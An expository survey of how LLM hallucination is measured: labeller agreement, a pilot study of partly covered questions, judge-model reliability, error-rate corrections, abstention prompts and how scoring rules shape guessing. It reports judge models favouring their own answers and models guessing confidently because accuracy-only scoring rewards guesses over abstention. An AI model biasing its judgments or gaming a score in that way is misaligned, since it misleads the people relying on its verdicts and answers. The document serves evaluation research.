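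Some disagreement comes from the language itself. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) collected five labels for each of 4,000 translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions, and the labellers were split on 29% to 32% of them. One case depended on whether "cigarette" has to mean tobacco. People may also have different ideas of what a hallucination is. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) gives this as a partial explanation for the many conflicts among its human adjudicators.

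Labellers agree more when the hard cases are removed. *FaithBench* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.748 for summaries that were clearly faithful or clearly bad, but 0.58 once borderline ones were included. In *LongNovel* (2026), where the labelling rules filtered out ambiguous cases, kappa ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 depending on the type of hallucination. Kappa was also high in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), at 0.94 to 0.98, where the two labellers had verified answers and a clear rule that a hedged wrong answer was an error, not a hallucination. These high figures are a poor guide to agreement on thin-evidence tests, where many answers are borderline.

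Agreement also depends on how much text each label covers. In *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of labelled answers based on documents, two people agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of specific passages.

Two labellers can also miss the same mistake. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a refined set. The refined set marks at least one hallucination in 676 responses that the original labellers had passed. Of all the newly marked passages, 39% generalised beyond the source, 25% contained a numerical or logical error, and 18% stated an inference as fact. In one case, the source said that 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Errors like these are easy to miss because most of the sentence is right.

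### A test of partly covered questions

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how well a judge model handles such errors. His pilot study, published in November, uses three-part questions with a separate label for each part. In one question, about the surcharge that migrants pay for British healthcare, the user asks whether they have to pay it, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family.

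There are five such questions, on immigration, studying abroad and software. Each comes with six versions of the reference material, which makes 30 cases. Three versions cover one part each, one covers the first two parts, one covers the first and third, and one covers all three. Across the 30 cases, the material covers 50 parts and leaves out 40.

Mohammadi wrote some of the incomplete versions to invite a wrong inference. One states that the user must pay the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the user, but omits what that entitlement is. A model might easily conclude that healthcare is free for all of them.

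A judge model gave each part one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Does the material cover the part? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answered from the material only |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answered, but added an unsupported claim |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Didn't answer |
| Correct withholding | No | Made no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Made a claim anyway |
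| Refusal | Either | Declined on safety or policy grounds |

For each case, Mohammadi sampled five answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and five from Llama 3.1 8B. He used random sampling because setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable, had not made it stable. In an earlier test at temperature 0, nine of ten runs of one case gave the same verdict, but six days later every run gave the opposite verdict.

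He then repeated the test with an added sentence in the prompt that told the models to answer only from the material and to say so if it didn't cover a part. With Haiku as the judge, the rates were as follows.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims (uncovered parts) | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Answer plus claim (covered parts) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
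| Unnecessary withholding (covered parts) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Parts handled correctly | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

The instruction nearly eliminated unsupported claims, though Llama then withheld 7% of the answers it should have given. Mohammadi concludes that the high rates reflect how the models behave when they aren't told how to use the material, and that they can refrain from making unsupported claims.

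The 0.71 and 0.90 figures aren't rates of confident confabulation, because the rubric counts a claim as unsupported even if the model hedges it or the claim is true. British visa rules are well documented, so the models may have learned many of these answers in training. The withholding verdicts also don't measure whether a model expresses uncertainty, because a model that silently skips an uncovered part gets the same credit as one that admits it doesn't know.

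### Slightly strengthened claims

To check the judge, Mohammadi labelled three random samples of ten answers (30 parts per sample) without seeing its verdicts. He changed the rubric after each of the first two samples.

| Round | Rubric | Parts agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No verdict for added claims | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | "Answer plus claim" added | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3, Haiku 4.5 as judge | Rules for borderline cases added | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
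| 3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | Same as above | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Both disagreements in the first round were about answers with an added claim, which the rubric didn't yet cover. The new verdict covered these answers but was much harder to apply. Mohammadi reviewed the twelve disagreements in the second round and found that five were his own mistakes, three were added claims that the judge had missed, and four were borderline.

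In the third round, most disagreements were about answers that made slightly stronger claims than the material did. For example, the material might say that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model might answer with a flat "No". It might also turn "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". When Mohammadi reviewed his disagreements with Haiku, he found three strengthened answers that Haiku had missed and three close paraphrases that he had wrongly flagged. He preferred Haiku's label in two other cases, and two were borderline.

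The library note could lead to the same problem if it said that Thomas Hale "helped to pay" for the building. "Thomas Hale paid for the library" would then look like a summary but claim more than the note does. Mohammadi and the judge could both easily tell an answer from no answer but had trouble telling an answer from a slightly strengthened one, a difference the overall kappa does not show.

The third-round samples are too small to compare the two judges, since Sonnet agreed with Mohammadi on only two more parts than Haiku did. The drop after the first round is too large to be due to chance alone, but the rounds also used different answers, so the new rubric may not explain all of it.

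### Why RAGAS penalised honest answers

RAGAS is a widely used set of automatic measures for answers based on documents. Its faithfulness score is the share of an answer's statements that the supplied text supports. Mohammadi ran it on 20 of the answers he had labelled by hand and took any score below 1 to mean that the answer contained an unsupported claim. RAGAS matched his labels on 15 of the 20, compared with 19 for his own judge.

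Even the 15 matches overstate how well RAGAS agreed with Mohammadi. It scored every answer below 1, including the five he considered clean, so it matched him only on the answers he had flagged. Its kappa is 0, and he found that no other cut-off would separate the flagged answers from the clean ones.

RAGAS counts anything the text doesn't state as unsupported, including advice, simple arithmetic and "I don't have that information". For example, the answer "The library opened in 1907. I don't know who designed it" would score 0.5, because the text supports the first statement but doesn't include anything about what the model knows. "The library opened in 1907. Edward Lyle designed it" would also score 0.5. This makes the score unsuitable for tests in which the text is incomplete on purpose, though, as Mohammadi says, it isn't a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether an answer stays within its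 text.

RAGAS also measures correctness by comparing an answer with a reference answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used this measure alongside a judge with a detailed rubric. The two ranked 15 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.56. Random errors can cancel out when scores are averaged to rank models, but they still matter when identifying which answers were made up.

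### When the judge changes

Mohammadi then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel all the answers. It was much stricter, as these results for the prompt without the extra instruction show.

| | Haiku 4.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku's answers: parts handled correctly | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Llama's answers: parts handled correctly | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Haiku's answers: answer plus claim | 0.25 | 0.56 |
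| Llama's answers: answer plus claim | 0.26 | 0.41 |

With Haiku as the judge, Haiku's answers handled 10 percentage points more parts correctly than Llama's, with a 95% interval of 1 to 19 points. The difference disappeared when Sonnet judged the same answers. Haiku's answers were then 2 points behind, with an interval from 11 points behind to 8 ahead.

One possible reason is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Switching the judge from Haiku to Sonnet raised the measured rate of added claims by 31 points for Haiku's answers but only 15 for Llama's, as we would expect if Haiku had favoured its own. But Haiku's added claims may also be harder to spot, and Mohammadi rightly says his data can't separate the two explanations.

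Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested a related kind of self-preference. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review earlier verdicts and told it that the verdicts were either its own or another model's. This changed its accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The label "your own" therefore seems to have little effect, but a judge might still favour a familiar style of writing without being told whose it is.

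Mohammadi's study is small. One person wrote all 30 cases, the rubric and the hand labels, and he tested only two models, one of which was also the main judge. The second judge comes from the same company as the first. Haiku handled 99% of parts correctly once instructed, so the test can't separate stronger models under that prompt. We can't estimate from this study how often changing the judge reverses a comparison, but it shows that this can happen.

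### How hedges sway a judge

An LLM judge is a particular problem for a study of expressed uncertainty if the hedges themselves affect its verdicts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark, which tests for this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers that people have already marked right or wrong. The judge is given the question and a reference answer, and marks each answer as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often five judges were right about answers from GPT-4.

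| Judge | Right answers, no hedge | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, no hedge | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Every judge except GPT-4 Turbo was more likely to mark an answer wrong if it was hedged, whether or not the answer was correct. At GPT-4o's error rates as a judge, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right would have a measured accuracy of about 78% if it never hedged and 61% if it hedged every answer.

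Human judges did much better, with 87.3% accuracy on answers without hedges and 87.0% on answers with them, although their agreement with each other fell from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.68. Some hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". A judge could reasonably treat that as an abstention, so part of the effect may come from forcing judges to choose between "correct" and "incorrect".

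These judges are old, and newer ones seem less sensitive to wording. Yin and colleagues made the choice harder by pairing a hedged correct answer with a wrong one that used phrases like "It is definitively established that". Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Warning the judge about confident wording raised the two lower scores to about 96%. Without a matching result for plainly worded answers, we can't tell how many of the remaining errors were due to tone. Choosing between two answers may also be easier than judging one.

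The effect of more assertive wording also depends on the judging prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), it changed the probability of a verdict by at most 2 percentage points with one prompt and by 8 to 14 with another.

Invented evidence misled the judges far more than tone did. When Yin and colleagues added made-up citations to the wrong answers, Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer only 78.8% of the time and Gemma 51.0%, which is about chance. A warning raised these rates to 90.6% and 74.8%. A judge might therefore accept "Edward Lyle designed it, according to the 1908 *Architects' Register*" more readily than the same claim without a citation, even though the model made up the register too.

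### Consistent judges can be wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two answers or call a tie, the models matched human labels 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51.

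Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% excludes every comparison that people called a tie, and disagreements about ties probably account for much of the remaining gap. The raw percentage is still misleading, partly because it omits the closest cases.

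A judge's performance on one benchmark was often a poor predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers. Only Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro combined high kappas on JudgeBench (0.88 and 0.84) with ranks near the top on the other two benchmarks. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning for several models, so some of those models might do better in ordinary use.

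A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so it almost always gave the same verdict twice, but it favoured answers in one position so strongly that they won about 69% of comparisons instead of 50%. Position doesn't matter when a judge reads one answer at a time, as in most thin-evidence tests, but the judge can still make the same error on every run, such as mistaking "records suggest Edward Lyle" for an unhedged claim.

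Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models agreed with each other far more than three human labellers did, but their shared pattern differed from human judgment. Three judges that make the same errors are little better than one, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how closely judges' errors are correlated, separately from their accuracy.

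### Correcting a rate for judge error

If we know how often a judge makes mistakes, we can correct the rate it reports. Its sensitivity is the share of real confident confabulations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it passes. The observed rate includes both real confabulations and false alarms:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

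Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the formula corrects an observed rate of 30% to (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 29%, and an observed rate of 12% to 0.02 / 0.70, or about 3%. This judge would flag 10% of answers even if the model never confabulated, so most of the 12% are false alarms.

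With these error rates, the judge overstates true rates below 33% and understates higher ones. Correcting for these errors lowers Model A's observed rate from 25% to 21% and Model B's from 18% to 11%. The difference grows from 7 points to 10, but its margin of error grows in proportion, so the difference could still be due to chance.

Researchers must estimate the sensitivity and specificity from hand-labelled answers, which adds further uncertainty. Suppose they have labelled 50 confabulations and 50 other answers and tested the model on 200 items. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected 3% has a margin of about 13 points, so the true rate could be from 0% to 16%. When confabulation is rare, most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. If the 100 labelled answers were instead 90 other answers and ten confabulations, the margin would fall to about 11 points.

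The correction can't make up for a judge that misses the vast majority of failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a transaction-handling system. If such a judge reports no failures, we learn almost nothing about the true rate. Even the result of 0.00 for instructed Haiku in Mohammadi's test rose to 0.02 when Sonnet was the judge.

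### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the hand-labelled answers and the test answers. Lee and colleagues show that if this holds, the formula works even when the two sets contain different shares of correct answers. But the rates may differ if the two sets come from different models, because models word their answers differently and judges react to wording.

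Suppose two models both have a true confident confabulation rate of 20%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but its specificity is 0.9 for the first model and 0.8 for the second, because the second often uses unusual hedges that the judge misses. The observed rates are 24% and 32%. If we correct both with the sensitivity and specificity measured on the first model, we get 20% and 31%, which widens the false difference between the models from 8 points to 11.

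Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse real case when comparing the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but judgments by Mistral Large made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

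This happened because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, where the judge did little better than guessing. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. Another method, which starts from the hand-labelled accuracy and uses the judge only to adjust it, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points.

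Similar error rates don't guarantee that a shared correction will compare models fairly. On Fiedler's maths questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's error rates didn't differ significantly between them, but the shared correction made Gemma look clearly worse.

Error rates can change between tasks for the same reasons. A judge that easily detects an invented architect may miss a "should" that has become a "must" in a clinical guideline. Using its sensitivity on library questions to correct the clinical rate would then make that rate too low.

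### A labelling protocol

These results suggest some rules for labelling answers in a thin-evidence test.

1. **Have two people label each answer blind.** They shouldn't see the model's name, the judge's verdict or each other's labels, and at least one of them should have had no part in writing the rubric. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained labellers were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The pair should calculate their agreement before they discuss any answers.
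2. **Report agreement for each category.** People may agree on nearly every abstention and on hardly any strengthened claims. For judges, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends giving the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers for each line of the rubric.
3. **Allow the label "undecidable".** Forcing a choice on "records suggest Edward Lyle" hides a real ambiguity. If 50 of 200 answers are confident confabulations and another ten are undecidable, the rate is between 25% and 30%, and researchers can report both ends.
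4. **Use a second judge from another model family.** It should label the same answers, and the report should give both sets of rates. If the judges disagree about which model is better, researchers should settle the question with more hand labels or leave it open.
5. **Measure the judge's errors separately for each model and type of task.** The hand-labelled sample needs enough answers from each to show whether the error rates differ. If they do, a shared correction is unsafe.
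6. **Repeat the hand check after every change to the rubric.** A new judge or a new kind of question calls for one too. The check should use fresh answers, because researchers who have just rewritten a rubric to settle ten awkward cases will naturally find that it handles those ten well.

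## How instructions, scoring rules and training change the rates

The measured rate depends on how researchers ask the question, even when every label is correct. In Mohammadi's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and adding one sentence to the prompt cut that to none. A confident confabulation rate therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and it also reflects which answers the developer rewarded during training.

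### Telling a model when to abstain

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared five ways of getting small models to abstain. The experiment, published in August, used 1,000 questions and three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Every question came with five passages, in up to four versions:

- In the supportive version, all five passages contain the evidence, with repeats where only one or two such passages exist.
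- In the degraded version, related but unhelpful passages replace two of the five.
- In the missing version, all five are related but unhelpful.
- In the misleading version, four are unhelpful and the fifth supports a wrong answer, because software has swapped the right name, date or number for another.

In the library example, the misleading passage would credit Samuel Orme instead of Walter Finch. The software could make a clean swap for only 532 questions, and the results below for missing and misleading evidence come from those questions.

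The basic prompt told the model to use only the passages. The second also told it to abstain if they didn't contain enough information, and the third added that it should first reason about whether they did. The other two methods used the second prompt and then had the model answer again from memory. One abstained if the two answers disagreed, and the other abstained if a separate program judged that any passage contradicted the remembered answer. Both ignored the remembered answer if the model wasn't confident in it.

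| Method | Abstains, evidence missing | Abstains, evidence misleading | Answers, evidence supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 94% | 41.8% | 91.7% |
| Told when to abstain | over 99% | 58.4% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason first | 100% | 62.2% | 78.5% |
| Compares answer with memory | over 99% | 86.7% | 33.4% |
| Checks passages against memory | over 99% | 86.0% | 54.7% |

When the evidence was missing, telling models when to abstain had the largest effect on Phi-4-mini with questions from Google users. It answered 26.7% of them under the basic prompt and 1.0% with the instruction. The other two models rarely answered even under the basic prompt, but the response format may have contributed. Every model had to fill in a form that began with a choice between "answer" and "abstain", which signals that abstaining is allowed. The same models might abstain less often when answering in ordinary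 prose.

The instruction also turned 378 answers into abstentions when the passages were supportive, and 173 of those answers had been right.

The results for misleading passages don't give a confabulation rate, because Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even a correct one. Under the second prompt, 63% of these answers repeated the planted error and only 3% were right. Repeating the error, as with the false version of the library note, means relying on a bad source, not inventing an answer. The prompt asked whether the passages contained enough information, and they did. Some of the remaining third may be inventions, but that third would also include answers that shortened the planted name, such as "Orme".

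Checking against memory helps only if the model remembers something. When answering the harder set of questions from memory, Phi-4-mini abstained 95% of the time, so the check changed almost nothing. The check had a much larger effect on Llama 3.1 8B, reducing the share of misleading questions from Google users that it answered from 74.3% to 10.4%. But Llama could correctly answer at most 32.7% of those questions from memory, so at least about half of the extra abstentions came from a wrong memory that disagreed with a wrong passage. Wrong memories also conflict with good passages, which helps explain why this method discarded half of the answers that the models had got right under the second prompt.

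### How a score sets the threshold for guessing

A scoring rule can encourage guessing even if no instruction mentions it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If a model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

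This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The table applies the rule to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold $t$ | Loss for a wrong answer | Expected score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

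Ordinary accuracy does not penalize wrong answers, so $t$ is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming the library's architect would still score higher on average by answering "Edward Lyle" than by abstaining. The net score of AA-Omniscience subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which sets $t$ to 0.5.

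*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep making confident errors because most tests score a wrong answer no lower than an abstention. Of the ten widely used tests it reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, offered partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented content. Developers who use such scores to choose training methods and models will tend to end up with models that guess. The paper proposes adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing tests and stating it in the question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess.

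OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point, a penalty of just 0.05 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

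Training on human ratings may also make models sound more confident. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on those ratings can earn more reward by sounding sure without becoming more accurate.

Scoring explains why guesses survive later training, and Kalai and colleagues also offer an explanation for how the guesses arise. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will make up at least about 20% of birthdays at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. The same problem would apply to facts about a town library that appear only once. The theorem covers models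 before developers train them as assistants, so it doesn't set a minimum confabulation rate for a finished chatbot.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked each question as usual, then with the scoring rule added. They also tried a consistency check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. These are the average scores with a one-point penalty for errors.

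| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score without any training. With no stated rule, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right and about 30% wrong, and it abstained on the remaining third. When it was instead told that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, it got 46% right. Its accuracy with no stated rule had therefore understated what it could recall, and its abstention rate depended partly on how readily it guessed.

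The consistency check shows why a developer might reject a method that reduces errors. Without a stated scoring rule, it lowered accuracy for all four models, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. With a stated rule, it improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the method, because Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining.

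The models didn't adjust enough when the penalty for errors rose. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They evidently answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the stated threshold.

### Objections to the incentive argument

The experiment shows that a scoring rule can change how a model answers and which method looks best, but not how much of the confabulation in current models comes from developers chasing accuracy scores. That link is plausible, since companies advertise these scores, but measuring it would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

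Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary use. Someone who asks who designed a library won't add that a wrong name loses nine points. A model could be careful only when a question mentions penalties, so tests that state a scoring rule can't replace tests with ordinary questions.

Someone also has to choose the penalty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) rescored the published SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024. Three of them are enough to show why the choice is difficult.

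| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 | −32.9 |

Of the eight models, o1-preview ranked first with a penalty of 1 but fifth with a penalty of 2. Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first with the higher penalty, despite answering only 5.7% of the questions correctly. A model that always abstained would have beaten all eight at both penalties. Ranking that model first makes sense for a user who can't tolerate errors, but a developer can't tell from these scores which model knows more. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, along with the abstention rate.

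Another objection is that companies have already trained models to abstain more often without any change to the tests. Ravikumar accepts that this training has helped but thinks it doesn't fix cases where a model is confident in a wrong answer. He calls this a conjecture, and he would give up the claim that new scoring is necessary if training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable abstention test. He also relies on a theorem that a system that reasons consistently and always answers must sometimes be wrong, but he concedes that current models don't meet its conditions, so it does little to settle the dispute.

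It may also be too late to test this claim cleanly. AA-Omniscience now contributes to a widely followed ranking, so some of the pressure to guess has already eased. If the next generation of models abstains more, better training or better scoring could explain the change.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, tested this on 20 datasets in 2025. Ravikumar reports that reasoning training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in subjects that the training had covered. The figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, with one model in each pair trained to reason.

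*The Reasoning Trap*, a study accepted for a 2026 conference, provides similar evidence. It tested models on requests that needed a tool, such as finding the current time in a town, when no tool was available or the only one was irrelevant. Ravikumar reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, made the models more likely to invent a tool call, even when they trained on school mathematics problems without tools. Prompting helped only slightly, and a further round of training reduced the invented calls but made the models less useful.

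One explanation is that such training rewards a correct final answer and gives no credit for saying that there isn't one. A model that learns always to produce a number may carry this habit over to questions about architects. If so, the problem comes from the reward rather than from reasoning itself. Setiawan's results are consistent with this explanation: asking models to reason before deciding slightly increased abstention.

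We can't tell from either study how large the effect is in current models, but Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that a recent leading model can avoid most wrong guesses.

### Rewarding abstention during training

Giving abstention its own reward during training could reduce confident confabulation. *TruthRL*, *Abstain-R1* and *Reinforced Hesitation*, for example, reward correct answers, abstentions and errors differently.

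In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question several times, and training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If eight attempts produce one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, and only right answers earn a point, the average reward is 0.125. Wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so training discourages them equally.

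If each error instead scores −1, the average falls to −0.5. The abstentions now score above average and become more likely, while the errors still score below it. If the model had got five attempts right and one wrong, again with two abstentions, the average would have been +0.5 and training would have discouraged abstention. The reward therefore favours abstention when errors outnumber right answers, so the threshold is again 0.5.

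Rewarding only right answers differs most from also penalising errors on questions that the model can't answer at all. If eight attempts at such a question produce six errors and two abstentions, rewarding only right answers scores every attempt 0, so the scores give training no signal. With a penalty for errors, the abstentions still score higher than the errors. Most thin-evidence questions are ones the model can't answer, and a training set that leaves them out can't teach a model much about them.

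A three-way reward gives no credit for a hedge that matches the model's confidence. If the grader treats "It was probably Edward Lyle" as an ordinary error, training will discourage the hedged guess as strongly as the unhedged one. If the grader treats it as an abstention, the model can avoid every penalty by adding "probably". SuffiCE avoids this problem by training confidence towards the measured success rate, but it doesn't train the wording of the answer.

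### Prompts for faithful wording

Developers can also try to change a model's wording without retraining it. In the *MetaFaith* study, Liu and colleagues used the cMFG score to measure how well the wording of 16 models matched the models' own confidence on ten datasets. They compared an ordinary prompt with several simple requests to express uncertainty. The table gives average scores for five of the models.

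| Model | Ordinary prompt | Best simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The scores in the second column are optimistic, because they come from whichever prompt scored best on each dataset. The gains also don't show that the models learned when to hedge, since a model could score 0.71 by adding "probably" to every claim. The requests made models hedge more, but mostly not when their confidence was low. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was between −0.22 and 0.23.

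More elaborate prompts produced small additional gains. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.65 on three sets of factual questions. Promising a model a reward for wording that matched its confidence raised the scores of all five models tested by 0.04 to 0.07, which suggests that a stated incentive can affect hedges as well as abstentions.

In the *MetaFaith* method, a master prompt asks one language model for strategies that encourage another to reflect on its own confidence, and the resulting text is used as an instruction for every question. Liu and colleagues report that this improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and that people preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time. The 61% is a best case and a relative increase, so a model that started at 0.41 would reach 0.66, still below the score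 for adding "probably" to everything. The human preference is encouraging, but people can prefer an answer's tone without knowing how sure the model was.

Methods that improve calibration don't necessarily improve faithfulness. One method has a model list relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. It reduced GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score (cMFG) on questions about obscure subjects from 0.57 to 0.21. Part of that drop may come from the measure. If each answer contains one claim and every confidence level is represented, cMFG can't fall below 0.25, however poorly the answers are worded, so a score of 0.21 suggests that some levels contained few or no answers.

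### Testing whether caution follows the evidence

Training on uncertainty markers could teach a model to sound cautious without teaching it to notice missing evidence. The model might learn to write "I don't know" when the notes are short, or "probably" when the subject is an old building. It would do well on any test that resembled its training. The self-questioning style that Gani and colleagues found after training on worked solutions was this kind of imitation.

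Researchers can detect this by withholding the evidence in ways the training didn't use. Each new method needs a control that looks similar but leaves the answer in place. Suppose a developer trained a model on library notes with the sentence naming the architect removed, then tested it on three sets of notes. The table shows how often the model might mark uncertainty about the architect.

| Change to the note | Name withheld | Name still present |
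|---|---|---|
| Sentence removed, as in training | 90% | 10% |
| Part of the note illegible | 88% | 85% |
| Note also names another building's architect | 20% | 12% |

The model looks excellent on the familiar kind of note, with a difference of 80 points. When a note is partly illegible, the model hedges regardless of whether the damage covers the architect's name or the price of the roof, so it is reacting to the damage itself. When the note names the architect of the railway station, the model usually gives that person as the library's architect. With 200 notes in each cell, the margins for the last two differences are about 7 points either way, so the 3-point difference could be due to chance and the 8-point one is barely distinguishable from zero. Reporting only the 88% would have hidden the problem with the illegible notes.

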